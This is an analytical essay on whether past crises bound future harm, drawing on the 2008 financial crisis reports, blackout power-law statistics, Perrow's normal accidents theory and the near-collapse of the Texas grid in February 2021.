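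If any one power plant had played no part in the events of 28 April, Spain would probably still not have been safe for long. The network had so little safety margin that a different plant could have started a cascade on another day. Red Eléctrica would more likely have made a difference by replacing the missing plant, which it decided not to do. After the blackout it kept more conventional plants running as a precaution, which suggests it could have done so earlier. But in October 2025 it warned that sudden voltage swings were again putting the grid at risk, so the weakness was not limited to one day's schedule.

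### Three explanations of the 2008 crisis

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to explain the 2008 crisis, but its ten members could not agree and in effect wrote three reports (R Street Institute, 2018). The six Democratic appointees signed the majority report, three of the four Republican appointees wrote a joint dissent, and the fourth, Peter Wallison, wrote his own.

The majority concluded that the crisis was avoidable. It said the collapse of the housing bubble set off the crisis, but it mostly blamed people who had ignored warnings. In its view, the Federal Reserve had the power to set stricter standards for mortgages, and the Securities and Exchange Commission had the power to make investment banks hold more capital (money from shareholders that absorbs losses), but neither used that power.

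The commission also referred possible crimes to prosecutors, according to The Fiscal Times' *WP Both Regulators Financial Institutions for Economic Collapse* (2011). Few senior bankers faced charges, but banks paid large settlements. In 2014 Bank of America agreed to pay $16.65 billion over its own mortgage business and those of two companies it had bought. But much of the riskiest behaviour, including heavy overnight borrowing, was legal.

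In their joint dissent, *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas listed ten essential causes and argued that none was enough on its own to produce the crisis. They accused the majority of treating everything that had gone wrong as a cause. Hennessey also said that he did not know whether the crisis had been avoidable (KUNC, *The Crisis Reports*, 2011).

Their best argument is a comparison across countries. If American regulators or lobbyists were essential to the crisis, similar failures should not have occurred where they had no influence. But Britain, Spain and Ireland also had housing bubbles, and large banks failed or needed rescue in about ten European countries, some with stricter rules. One objection is that these failures were not independent, since European banks had bought American mortgage securities and the panic spread from New York. That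 is a fair point about some German banks, but it is less convincing for Ireland and Spain, where banks had made huge property loans at home.

In *Dissenting Statement*, Wallison (2011) came closest to naming a single culprit. He concluded that American housing policy was the cause without which history would have been different. Since 1992 the government had pushed the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, among others, to finance more loans to people on lower incomes. Wallison argued that competition for these borrowers lowered lending standards throughout the market. By his count, this led to 27 million subprime and other risky loans, half of all American mortgages. He wrote that other countries had bubbles too, but only small housing losses when those bubbles deflated.

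Wallison was right that a housing bubble does not always lead to a banking crisis. Australia, for example, had a bubble and no crisis. But his claim that losses abroad were small is hard to reconcile with Ireland, whose crisis cost more than a year's output. David Min of the Center for American Progress also disputed his count of risky loans, arguing that many of them defaulted far less often than true subprime loans.

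Avery and Brevoort (2011), in *The subprime crisis*, tested the effect of housing policy on lending. The Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to lend in poorer areas, and the targets for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both applied to neighbourhoods below certain income thresholds. If these policies had caused bad lending, neighbourhoods just below a threshold should have done worse than those just above it. Avery and Brevoort found little evidence of this. Areas that relied more on lenders covered by the Act had fewer late payments.

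The comparison at the threshold would miss a general fall in standards that affected both sides equally, which is what Wallison believed happened. But if the policy was strong enough to create half of the country's mortgages, it is surprising that it had so little visible effect where it applied most directly. Housing policy may have made the crisis somewhat worse, but it was probably not the decisive cause.

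The joint dissent also helps explain why removing a single firm would have changed little. It distinguishes contagion, in which one firm's failure brings down another, from a common shock, in which many firms fail separately because they made the same bet. Removing the first firm can stop contagion but not a common shock. In September 2008, ten large institutions failed, nearly failed or had to restructure, mostly because of losses on housing. This supports Mishkin's view that another failure might have set off the panic if Lehman Brothers had survived.

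It is harder to judge what would have happened if the Federal Reserve had acted. No other body could set lending standards for every American mortgage lender, so nobody else would have made up for its failure. Stricter standards would probably have made the American crisis smaller, but they would not have removed the European property bubbles or banks' dependence on short-term loans. The Federal Reserve could have prevented much of the damage, but the crisis also depended on what thousands of lenders, borrowers and investors did.

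### The earthquake of 2011

The Japanese earthquake that set off the parts shortages was nobody's fault, but the spread of the shortages emerged from choices that thousands of companies had made separately. Each had chosen cheap suppliers and small stocks, and together these choices meant that a local disaster could stop factories far away.

No manufacturer could have prevented this alone. A carmaker that holds more stock pays the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to its other suppliers, who would otherwise lose orders. So each company may sensibly hold less stock than would be best for all of them.

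Without the earthquake, this shortage would not have happened. But the Thai floods caused another later the same year, which suggests that the supply chains were vulnerable to many triggers. Some individual factories, however, made a large difference. The chipmaker Renesas supplied a large share of the world's microcontrollers for cars, and the earthquake badly damaged one of its main plants. If that plant had stood elsewhere, carmakers would have lost much less production. A failure can therefore spread through thousands of firms and still depend heavily on one of them.

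### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will fail disastrously from time to time even if everyone tries to run them safely. He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent. The parts of these systems interact in ways that operators can't foresee or quickly understand, which he called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, which means that one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that there is no time to correct a mistake.

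His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The pumps that supplied cooling water stopped, and closed valves blocked the backup supply. A relief valve then opened as designed but failed to close, and the reactor lost coolant. An indicator light made it look as if the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was small, and the plant's designers had planned for most of them individually.

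Perrow also thought that extra safety devices could backfire, because they add parts that can interact in unexpected ways. Two blackouts offer some support for this. In 2003 protective relays spread the cascade by disconnecting lines that had no fault, and in 2025 automatic load shedding may have raised the voltage further.

Critics reply that inquiries regularly find specific negligence. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, argued that even Three Mile Island was not a normal accident. A relief valve had stuck open in much the same way at an Ohio plant in 1977, and an engineer had warned of the danger, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. A Japanese parliamentary commission called the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident man-made, although a tsunami had set it off. The plant's operator and regulators had known that it needed better protection.

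Perrow accepted part of this criticism. He thought most disasters came from ordinary failures of management and true normal accidents were rare. In *The Meltdown Was Not an Accident* (2010), he denied that the 2008 crisis was one. The financial system was complex and tightly coupled, but in his view the crisis happened mainly because powerful people knowingly took risks and weakened the rules.

But finding negligence after a disaster does not show that negligence explains it. Investigators usually search failed systems for mistakes more thoroughly than they search similar systems that kept working. Suppose 60 of 100 utilities neglect the trees near their power lines, and one of those 60 has a huge blackout. An inquiry will correctly find neglect, but the other 59 were equally careless and had no huge blackout. To learn how much the neglect mattered, investigators would have to compare the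 careless utilities with the 40 careful ones.

We should also expect this kind of neglect in any large system, because rules that prevent a collapse only if hundreds of organisations all follow them will sooner or later fail. Perrow's theory therefore seems too pessimistic about whether people can prevent particular disasters, but more plausible as an explanation of why small failures sometimes become large ones.

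### If a crisis was only partly emergent

The premise that past crises were emergent is true of how they spread, but less true of how they began or why nobody stopped them. How they spread matters most for an upper bound on harm. Careful tree-trimming makes a blackout less likely, but once a cascade starts, its size depends on the network and its defences. Evidence that a crisis was avoidable is therefore more useful for estimating how often such crises will happen than for estimating how large they can get.

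There is usually no way to isolate the emergent harm by subtracting the harm that culprits caused. In the example of the nine power plants, correcting either the operator's failure or the plants' failure would have prevented the whole blackout, so each failure accounts for 100% of the harm and the two shares add up to 200%.

A defender of the bounding argument has to decide which crises count. If a crisis counts only when no single party could have prevented it, very few qualify, and 2003 and probably 2025 do not. If a crisis counts whenever the failure spread through many parties' decisions, many more qualify, but so does the Great Depression. The Federal Reserve let banks fail in the early 1930s and neglected its oversight of mortgage lending before 2008, so it would be inconsistent to exclude the Depression as a policy error and keep 2008 as an emergent failure.

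Russia's collapse in the 1990s spread partly as suppliers abandoned their old customers, and that part belongs in the record, even though nobody can say how many of the deaths it caused. The collapse is easier to exclude because political leaders set it off deliberately and did not merely fail to stop it, but the trigger is a weak reason for ignoring what followed. The 2011 parts shortage also had a trigger outside the supply chain, and it is still good evidence of how far a stoppage can spread.

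## Why the worst crisis so far may not be the worst possible

The third premise of the bounding argument is that the worst past crisis, whichever crises count as emergent, is near the worst that can happen. A similar assumption would be safe for adult height, because the tallest person in a large crowd is only slightly taller than the next tallest, but it would have been wrong for blackouts. The largest North American blackout between 1984 and 2002 cut off 30,390 megawatts (MW), according to Weron and Simonsen's *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*. The blackout of August 2003 cut off 61,800 MW.

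### Power-law tails

Blackout sizes seem to follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large events are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. The usual model is a power law. If the tail starts at size x_min, the chance that an event in the tail is larger than x is

(x_min / x)^α

The tail exponent α determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. Events ten times as large are ten times as rare when α = 1 and a hundred times as rare when α = 2.

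If α is above 1, the average size is α × x_min / (α − 1). If α is 1 or less, there is no finite average. For example, when α = 1 and x_min = 1, events of size 2 to 4 are half as common as events of size 1 to 2 but twice as large on average, and the same is true of each further doubling in size. Every doubling therefore adds the same amount to the average, about 0.7, and there is no limit to the number of doublings. A real list of events always has an average, but with a tail this heavy the average tends to keep rising as the list gets longer.

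Exponents from different papers are easy to confuse. Some papers give α, the exponent for the chance of exceeding a given size. Others give the exponent for the density, which describes how common events of almost exactly a given size are, and which is larger by one. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives a density exponent of 2.3 for American blackouts, so α is 1.3. A reader who mistook 2.3 for α would think that blackouts at least ten times as large are 200 times as rare, when the right figure is 20.

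### How often records fall, and by how much

Suppose crises are independent and all come from one unchanging distribution. After n crises, the next one is as likely as any of the others to be the largest of the n + 1, so its chance of setting a record is 1/(n + 1), as *Extremes and Records* (2019) explains. By the same reasoning, the chance that at least one of the next m crises sets a record is m/(n + m). Laeven and Valencia count 164 banking crises, so the chance that at least one of the next 20 would be worse than all of them is 20/184, or about 11%. At the average pace since 1970, 20 crises would take about seven years. The chance rises to 50% over the next 164 crises.

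*A record-driven growth process* (2008) notes that these chances are the same for every distribution, because a record depends only on how the events rank by size. Heavy tails therefore don't make records more frequent, but do make them larger.

A long-standing record is weak evidence that losses have a limit. None of the 13 crises in Laeven and Valencia's latest update exceeded Kuwait's loss, but even if losses have no limit, the chance that one would was only 13/164, or 8%. *Records in a changing world* adds that when a record is broken in a long sequence, the previous record is about equally likely to have been set at any earlier point. Many records therefore stand for a long time before they are broken.

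Under a power law, events larger than the old record follow the same law, with the old record in place of x_min. The average new record is therefore α/(α − 1) times the old one.

| Tail exponent α | Median new record, relative to the old one | Average new record, relative to the old one | Chance that a new record is over ten times the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | infinite | 10% |
| 1.3 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 5% |
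| 2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.01% |

A few enormous events pull up the average size of new records, so most new records are much smaller than that average. With α = 1.3 and 164 past events, the chance that at least one of the next 20 is more than ten times as large as the worst so far is about 0.6%. A prediction that the next few crises will not be much worse than the worst on record will probably be right, but an upper bound has to hold for later crises too. Over the next 164 events, the chance of one more than ten times as large as the current record rises to about 5%.

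### How heavy the tail of blackouts is

*Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) found a power-law tail in 15 years of North American blackouts and suggested that grids behave like a sandpile. As grains fall on the pile, its slope steepens until it is barely stable, and then a single grain can set off a slide of almost any size. Growing demand pushes a grid towards its limit in the same way, and engineers strengthen the network after each failure, so the grid stays close to the point where it can only just cope.

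Weron and Simonsen extended the data to 2002 and found that α was about 1. They doubted the sandpile explanation, partly because long gaps between blackouts were more common than they thought it allowed. They also found that about 30% of blackouts happened in July and August. In *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (2016), Carreras, Newman and Dobson replied that the gaps fit random triggers whose frequency slowly changes, and that the timing of the triggers is separate from how far a failure spreads.

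Both sides agree that the tail is heavy. Using 22 years of data, Carreras and colleagues estimate α at between 0.82 and 1.16, depending on the region and on whether they measure blackouts by lost power or by customers affected. The fit is poor for lost power in the eastern grid. They advise against using average blackout size because it varies too much from one period to another.

The case for an exact power law is weaker. Clauset and colleagues had data on 211 blackouts, only about 59 of them in the tail. A power law fitted the tail well, but so did a log-normal distribution, in which the largest events become rare somewhat faster. They could not rule out an exponential distribution either. Of the 24 data sets they examined, from city populations to earthquakes, only the frequency of words in a novel gave convincing support for a power law over the alternatives.

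An exponential tail would support the bounding argument. The part of an exponential distribution above any level has the same shape as the whole (*Records in stochastic processes*, 2012). If events in the tail are on average 1 unit above its starting point, a new record is on average 1 unit above the old one, whether the old record was 5 or 50. However, the 2003 blackout, which came after Clauset and colleagues' data ended, was twice the size of the previous record. That jump fits a power law with α near 1 much better than an exponential. Heavy tails also appear in other countries. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates equivalent to an α of 0.6 to 0.8 for New Zealand, Sweden, Norway and China.

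Researchers still dispute the cause of the heavy tail. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, trace it to the sizes of cities. When lines fail and a grid splits into islands, at least one island has too little generation. The shortage is roughly proportional to the island's population, which depends mainly on its largest city because a few cities are far larger than the rest. They estimate α at 1.31 for American blackouts and 1.37 for American cities.

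The match is suggestive, but it could be a coincidence, because other estimates of α for blackouts range from about 0.8 to 1.3. Their simulation of the German grid didn't produce a power law, which they attribute to its small number of nodes and fixed city populations. If they are right, strengthening the network would make large blackouts only modestly less likely and leave α unchanged, so they suggest investing in local generation and storage to help people get through blackouts.

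These exponents describe the size of blackouts, measured by the people or power cut off, but their length may be distributed differently. Nesti and colleagues cite evidence that very long blackouts are much rarer than very large ones, which supports using past crises to bound future harm. But Hartmann and colleagues find heavy tails in how long individual power stations and lines stay out of service, so very slow repairs may be more likely than past blackouts would lead us to expect.

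### Economic disasters and bank losses

The evidence from economic disasters is more favourable to the third premise. Barro and Jin (2011), in *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters*, studied 157 falls in GDP per head of about 10% or more, in 36 countries since 1870. Because no country can lose more than 100% of its GDP, they measured each disaster by the ratio of normal output to output at the lowest point. A 50% fall gives a ratio of 2, and a 75% fall gives 4.

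A single power law had an exponent (α) of almost 7 but predicted too few of the largest disasters. When Barro and Jin gave the upper tail its own exponent, it was about 4. At that value, only one in 16 of the falls that reach 50% also reach 75%.

The blog post *Downturns Are Not Existential Risks* concludes that economic downturns lack a long tail and so do not threaten the existence of civilisation, which is much like the third premise. It bases this on a 2009 version of *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters*, which put α near 5, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 7.

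That inference is fragile because the data may leave out the worst cases. Greece, Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore have no output figures for part of the Second World War. Barro and Jin thought so few gaps would make little difference. Wang and Xiao (2020), in *Estimation and Inference about Tail Features with Tail Censored Data*, treated the four missing cases as the largest disasters and got a far heavier tail. Their 95% interval for 1/α is 0.57 to 1.00, which gives an interval for α of 1 to about 1.75. (They describe α as less than 1, but that doesn't match their interval.) At these values, 30% to 50% of the falls that reach 50% would also reach 75%.

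Nobody knows whether those four cases were the worst, so Wang and Xiao's estimate may be too pessimistic. A defender of the bounding argument could also object that wartime collapses are not emergent failures, but the same objection applies to Barro and Jin's α of 4, because the two world wars caused many of the largest disasters they included.

How researchers measure a slump also matters. Pueyo (2013), in *Is it a power law distribution?*, used the percentage fall itself and found that 263 contractions between 5.5% and 50% fit a power law with an α below 1. This law can't continue far beyond 50%, because it would soon predict falls of more than 100%. The seven largest contractions depart from it slightly, but chance could explain that, so we can't tell from the data where the law stops holding. An older study, *Power Law Distribution of the Duration and Magnitude of Recessions*, found that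 a power law predicted more very large recessions than had occurred, which is some evidence of a limit.

For banking crises, Laeven and Valencia's figures suggest a thin tail. A rough estimate from the ten crises that cost more than a year's output puts α between 5 and 7, which would make the average new record about 170–180% of a year's output, compared with 143% for Kuwait. With only ten crises, the margin of error is about a third of the estimate. The measure also keeps the tail thin because it counts only four years of losses. For a crisis to reach 200%, output would have to average half its trend over those four years.

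Losses at individual banks have a much heavier tail. In 2004 Marco Moscadelli of the Bank of Italy analysed about 47,000 operational losses, such as those from fraud and failed computer systems, that 89 banks had reported. He estimated an α below 1 in six of eight lines of business. These losses are not systemic crises, but they show that a financial loss can be far larger than any in a firm's own records. The tail for share prices is in between. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) puts α at about 3 for daily movements in the Dow Jones index between 1896 and 2000.

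Evidence on supply chains is scarce. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) estimates an α of about 0.9 for countries' exposure to disrupted shipping, but statistical tests reject a power law for the country-level data. For individual sectors within countries, α is about 1.9, and a log-normal distribution fits somewhat better than a power law.

Wars have the heaviest tails. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* gives an α of about 0.4 for them, and Clauset and colleagues' estimate, which adjusts for population, is equivalent to 0.7. A thin tail for lost output is therefore little reassurance if the harm from a depression includes a war it helps to cause.

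### Where the tail has to end

No blackout can be larger than the grid it happens on, so a real power law has to stop somewhere. Such a limit makes the average new record finite. If the system is ten times the size of the worst failure so far, the average new record with α = 1 is about 2.6 times the old one. With α = 1.3, the limit lowers the average from 4.3 times the old record to 2.3 times.

Occasionally, the worst crisis so far has already reached a physical limit. The 2025 blackout covered all of mainland Spain and Portugal, so a future one could not reach more of that area, though it could last longer or reach more of Europe. The 2003 blackout hit only about 10% of the demand on North America's eastern grid, so the physical limit there is about ten times higher. Carreras and colleagues note that none of North America's main grids has ever gone dark entirely. They say it is unclear whether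 such a blackout is extremely unlikely or whether these grids haven't existed long enough to have one.

A limit may also do little to prevent failures that come close to it. Sloothaak, Borst and Zwart (2018), in *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models*, analysed a network of N identical lines in which each failure adds load to the rest. When each failure causes about one more on average, the chance of losing at least k lines is proportional to

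√(1 − k/N) / √k

Without its numerator, this formula would be a pure power law with α = 0.5. The numerator accounts for the network's limited size. It equals 0.71 when k is half the network and 0.32 when k is 90% of it, so the chance of losing at least 90% of the lines is still about a third of what a power law without any limit would give. Real grids have defences that this model leaves out, but the model shows that a tail can stay heavy until almost everything has failed.

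In other models, we can infer very little about the largest failures from moderate ones. If each failure causes more than one other on average, many cascades still die out early, but the rest take down a large part of the network, and almost none stop in between. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, found this pattern in many of their simulations, including some based on a simplified map of the western American grid. Large blackouts on that grid typically took out about 40% of the lines if all overloaded lines failed at once, but only 6% if they failed one at a time. A grid like this could have small blackouts for decades, and we could not use them to predict how large the next one might be.

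For the world economy, the corresponding limit is a 100% fall in output, nearly seven times the fall between 1929 and 1932. That limit is much too high to support the claim that future crises will not be much worse than past ones. Justifying a tighter limit would require a mechanism that reliably stops a failure before it reaches the whole system.

### Clusters, short records and changing systems

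The 11% chance of a record assumes that crises are independent, but banking crises come in waves, as in 2007 and 2008. This need not change the result much. If the 164 crises had come in 41 waves and the next 20 came in 5, the chance that a new wave contained the worst crisis would be 5/46, which is still 11%. Waves matter more for the total harm to the world, which depends on how many countries each one hits. There have been far fewer than 164 worldwide slumps. If the Depression was the worst of ten such slumps, the next has a 1 in 11 chance of being worse.

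Short data series also leave α uncertain. Clauset and colleagues' estimate for blackouts has a margin of error of 0.3, which gives a range of 1.0 to 1.6. If α is 1.6, a new record is on average 2.7 times the old one, and if α is 1.0, that average is infinite. Near-misses can add some information, but very large events will always be scarce in the data.

The most serious problem is that the distribution can change. *Load Dependence of Power Outage Statistics* (Biswas and Goehring, 2018) examined 1,193 American outages between 2002 and 2016 and found that α was 1.15 by day and 1.78 at night, when people use less electricity. It was also lower in summer than in winter. At these values, and ignoring the size of the grid, a new daytime record would average almost eight times the old one, and a new night-time record 2.3 times. The same network is therefore more prone to very large failures when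 it is under more strain.

Growth also raises the chance of a new worst event. Suppose a system doubles in size, so that every failure is twice as large as it would have been, and α is 1.3. The chance that one of the next 20 events is larger than the worst of the previous 164 then rises from 11% to about 23%.

Change can also make a system safer. If the reliability rules that followed the 2003 blackout work, estimates of the present danger based on older data are too high. Some changes reduce one risk but increase another. Connecting two grids, for example, lets each import power in an emergency but also makes a larger blackout possible.

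## Near-misses and the interventions that limited the damage

A system that could fail completely may still have something that reliably stops the failure before that point. The fourth premise of the bounding argument is that whatever limited the damage in past crises would limit it again. This is easier to believe if the limit came from the system itself, as when buyers of hard drives switched manufacturers in 2011, than if it came from people whose intervention could have failed. In Texas in February 2021, the limit came from people, and we know to the second how much time they had left to act.

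### The Texas grid on 15 February 2021

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs a separate grid for most of the state, which can import just over 1,000 megawatts (MW) from its neighbours. On the evening of 14 February 2021, during a severe cold spell, demand reached a winter record of 69,871 MW. Power stations then began to fail, mostly because equipment had frozen, and Texas lost about 6,000 MW of generation in three hours. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), from an inquiry led by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), gives a minute-by-minute account of what followed.

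The shortage pulled the frequency below its normal 60 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second). ERCOT's automatic load shedding starts at 59.3 Hz, but many power stations had relays that would disconnect them after nine minutes below 59.4 Hz. If the frequency stayed between those two settings, the stations could disconnect before automatic load shedding began, so the grid depended mainly on its operators. Some automatic relays cut demand when the frequency came very close to 59.3 Hz, but only by about 276 MW.

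| Time | Frequency | Total demand ERCOT had ordered utilities to cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 59.944 Hz | 1,000 MW |
| 1:45 a.m. | 59.820 Hz | 2,000 MW |
| 1:50 a.m. | 59.496 Hz | 5,000 MW |
| 1:51 a.m. | below 59.4 Hz; the nine minutes begin | 5,000 MW |
| 1:54 a.m. | 59.304 Hz, the lowest point | 5,000 MW |
| 1:55 a.m. | 59.306 Hz, then back above 59.4 Hz | 8,500 MW |
| 2:02 a.m. | above 60 Hz | 10,500 MW |

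The frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for another 4 minutes and 37 seconds, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected, more than a quarter of what was still running.

FERC says only that this could "potentially" have blacked out the whole grid. ERCOT is supposed to reserve at least 25% of demand for automatic cuts, about 15,000 MW at that moment, which might have made up for most of the loss. But sudden cuts on that scale can make the voltage or frequency overshoot and knock out more power stations. Something similar happened on a small scale when the operators' cuts raised the frequency so fast that a 933 MW coal unit shut down.

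Some engineers suspected ERCOT of exaggerating the danger to distract from its handling of the storm. For T&D World's *When Minutes Are Critical*, the engineer Gene Wolf compared ERCOT's account with readings from an independent network of sensors and concluded that the grid had come within minutes of collapse. The readings are good evidence of how low the frequency went and for how long, but they can't show what would have happened if it had stayed low for nine minutes.

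### What a full collapse would have meant

A total blackout would have cut off about 26 million customers and forced ERCOT to attempt a black start, which it had never needed to do. Two days after the near-collapse, ERCOT's chief executive, Bill Magness, said that blackouts "could have occurred for months", according to The Texas Tribune (2021). A week later he told his board that a restart could take weeks, or longer in bad conditions.

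This was an informed judgement, but it came from the head of the organisation that had ordered the cuts and had reason to stress what they had prevented. Spain restored its grid in 16 hours, but it had help from France and Morocco, and most of its equipment was working. Of the 13 plants that ERCOT paid to be ready for a black start, six broke down at some point during the storm, one for 127 hours, according to Texas Public Radio's *If The Texas Power Grid Had Gone Down* (2021).

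The supply of natural gas makes the estimate especially uncertain. FERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) describes simulations showing that ERCOT has enough plants to restart the grid. Most of those plants run on gas, and the simulations assume that it keeps flowing, even though much of the gas industry needs electricity. Some plants also keep oil on site, enough for perhaps three or four days. That would probably be enough if the first attempts to restart the grid succeeded, but if they failed, the operators might run out of fuel before they could restore the gas supply. An outage of weeks would then be a reasonable guess.

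Two weeks without power for 26 million people is 364 million person-days, more than Puerto Rico lost in 2017 after Hurricane Maria. The actual power cuts in Texas affected more than 4.5 million people for up to four days, or at most about 18 million person-days. A full collapse might therefore have caused at least 20 times as many person-days without power.

### The cost of preventing it

In 2021, ERCOT's operators stopped the grid from collapsing by cutting off power to customers. The cuts lasted 70.5 hours and peaked at 20,000 MW. During a 2011 freeze, cuts had peaked at 4,000 MW, and utilities could rotate them among neighbourhoods. The 2021 cuts were so large that some customers had to go without power for days so that essential services could keep theirs, as Magness explained in S&P Global's *ERCOT lost almost half of generation capacity in storm* (2021).

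At least 210 people died, and most of the deaths were connected to the outages, from causes such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. The count includes only deaths that somebody linked to the event, so it probably misses many others, as such counts did after the 2003 blackout. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the losses at $80 billion to $130 billion, or roughly 4–7% of Texas's annual output. Spain's 2025 blackout cost about 0.1% of that country's annual output. A successful intervention can therefore be far more costly than a complete blackout that ends quickly.

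The cuts also made the shortage worse. Most of the gas facilities that FERC surveyed were not on the lists of customers to protect from cuts, so utilities disconnected some of the sites that supplied fuel to power stations. King, Rhodes and colleagues (2021), in *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts*, found that 67 sites in the fuel supply chain had signed up for a programme that let ERCOT cut their power in an emergency. Power outages caused 21.5% of the fall in gas production, according to FERC, but an unknown share of that was due to storm damage to power lines rather than the cuts. Gas supplies had begun to fail days before the cuts, so the cuts did not start the problem.

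The same storm hit the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), north of Texas. SPP lost generation equal to about 46% of its record winter demand, close to ERCOT's 49%. Yet it cut at most 2,718 MW of demand, for a little over four hours in total. It could import more than 6,000 MW from the eastern United States, where the weather was milder. The two grids may have had different amounts of spare capacity, but the comparison suggests that imported power limited the harm more than anything operators could do with their own equipment.

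### The rescues of 2008

In September 2008 the financial system also had very little time left before it failed. Investors were pulling cash out of money market funds. These funds held much of the commercial paper, the short-term debt that large companies issue to pay wages and suppliers, and the market for it almost shut. Bernanke later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that 12 of the 13 most important American financial institutions had been at risk of failing within a week or two. On 7 October the chairman of Royal Bank of Scotland told Alistair Darling, Britain's finance minister, that the bank would run out of money within hours. The Bank of England secretly lent it enough to stay open.

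The American government stopped the run on money market funds by guaranteeing their investors' money. The Federal Reserve lent banks money to buy the funds' commercial paper, and later bought commercial paper itself. It also lent to banks and investment banks against collateral, so they did not have to sell assets at panic prices.

Foreign banks needed dollars to repay their dollar debts, but their central banks could not create dollars. The Federal Reserve therefore swapped dollars for euros, pounds and other currencies, and agreed to reverse each exchange later at the same rate. The foreign central banks lent the dollars to their banks and took the risk that those banks would not repay.

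Loans help a bank that is short of cash, but not one that has lost too much money to repay its debts. Congress created the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) to address the second problem. The Treasury had planned to spend the money on bad assets held by banks, but those purchases proved too complicated to arrange in time, so the Treasury bought shares in the banks instead, starting with the nine largest.

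| Tool | Scale | Final cost to the US government |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency lending and asset purchases by the Federal Reserve | up to $1.8 trillion for commercial paper alone | $15 billion |
| Guarantees of banks' debts | up to $1.4 trillion | $4 billion |
| Capital for banks under TARP's main programme | about $205 billion at the peak | a profit of $16 billion |
| Currency swaps | about $580 billion at the peak | nothing |

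*The Financial Crisis*, a 2015 paper by the economists Alan Blinder and Mark Zandi for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank, puts the final cost of the whole response at $1.64 trillion. Most of that was tax cuts and extra spending to revive the economy. The rescue programmes cost the remaining $156 billion, about 1% of a year's output. But the government had to make promises to the financial system and the car industry worth more than $10 trillion, about three-quarters of a year's output, and they worked because lenders believed it could keep them.

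### The American economy without the rescue

In *How the Great Recession Was Brought to an End* (2010), Blinder and Zandi used a model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without the financial rescue, without the fiscal stimulus, and without either. They repeated the analysis in 2015 with a revised model and more data.

| | Actual | No response, 2010 estimate | No response, 2015 estimate |
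|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output from peak to lowest point | about 4% | about 12% | almost 14% |
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 16.5% | just under 16% |
| Jobs lost | about half as many as without the response | 16.6 million | more than 17 million |

In the 2010 version, the financial measures mattered more than the stimulus. Without them, output falls by about 6% and unemployment reaches 13%. If only the stimulus is removed, unemployment reaches almost 12%. The two also reinforced each other. In 2011 the combined response adds $1.84 trillion to output, while the separate effects add up to only $1.17 trillion. For example, a tax credit for home buyers supports house prices, which reduces banks' losses and makes the banks easier to rescue.

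The weakest part of the simulation is its treatment of the financial rescue. The model could not directly represent guarantees or new bank capital, so Blinder and Zandi treated the rescue as reducing three credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay. Spreads fell steeply after the rescue, but some of the fall might have happened anyway as the panic subsided. The model can estimate how much the fall in spreads helped the economy, but not how much of the fall the rescue caused, so Blinder and Zandi tried several assumptions about that share.

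John Taylor, an economist at Stanford University, objected more broadly that running the policies through a model shows only what the model implies and isn't evidence of what the policies did. He also argued that confused government action had caused much of the panic. Blinder and Zandi partly agree, because they think that saving Bear Stearns' creditors but not Lehman's turned a crisis that had seemed controllable into a panic. If so, the later rescue prevented some harm that an earlier intervention had made more likely.

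Romer and Romer's comparison makes Blinder and Zandi's estimate of the overall effect more plausible. In that comparison, having room to cut interest rates and borrow reduces the fall in output after a crisis by about 9 percentage points, similar to the 8 to 10 points that Blinder and Zandi attribute to the American response. However, the 9-point figure reflects interest rates and government budgets more than bank rescues.

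If the 2010 estimate is right, the American loss by Laeven and Valencia's four-year measure would have been about 48% of a year's output without the rescue, instead of 30%. That is still less than half of Ireland's loss, and a 12% fall in output is less than half as deep as the American fall in the Great Depression. But the estimate is better evidence that the rescue mattered than of a limit on how bad the crisis could have got without it. The model has no payment system that can stop and no banks that can bring each other down, so it leaves out the outcomes that worried officials most at the time.

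### Runs that stopped early

In March 2023 the American authorities acted before a bank run had time to spread widely. Silicon Valley Bank lost nearly a quarter of its deposits on 9 March and expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. Signature Bank then lost about a fifth of its deposits. About 90% of deposits at each bank were uninsured. By Sunday evening, 12 March, the government had promised to repay every depositor at the two banks, and the Federal Reserve had created a lending programme with generous terms.

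Private help was less successful. Eleven large banks supported a third bank, First Republic, but it failed on 1 May and JPMorgan Chase bought most of it. The Swiss central bank lent Credit Suisse 168 billion francs, about a fifth of the country's annual output, and the authorities arranged for its rival UBS to take it over.

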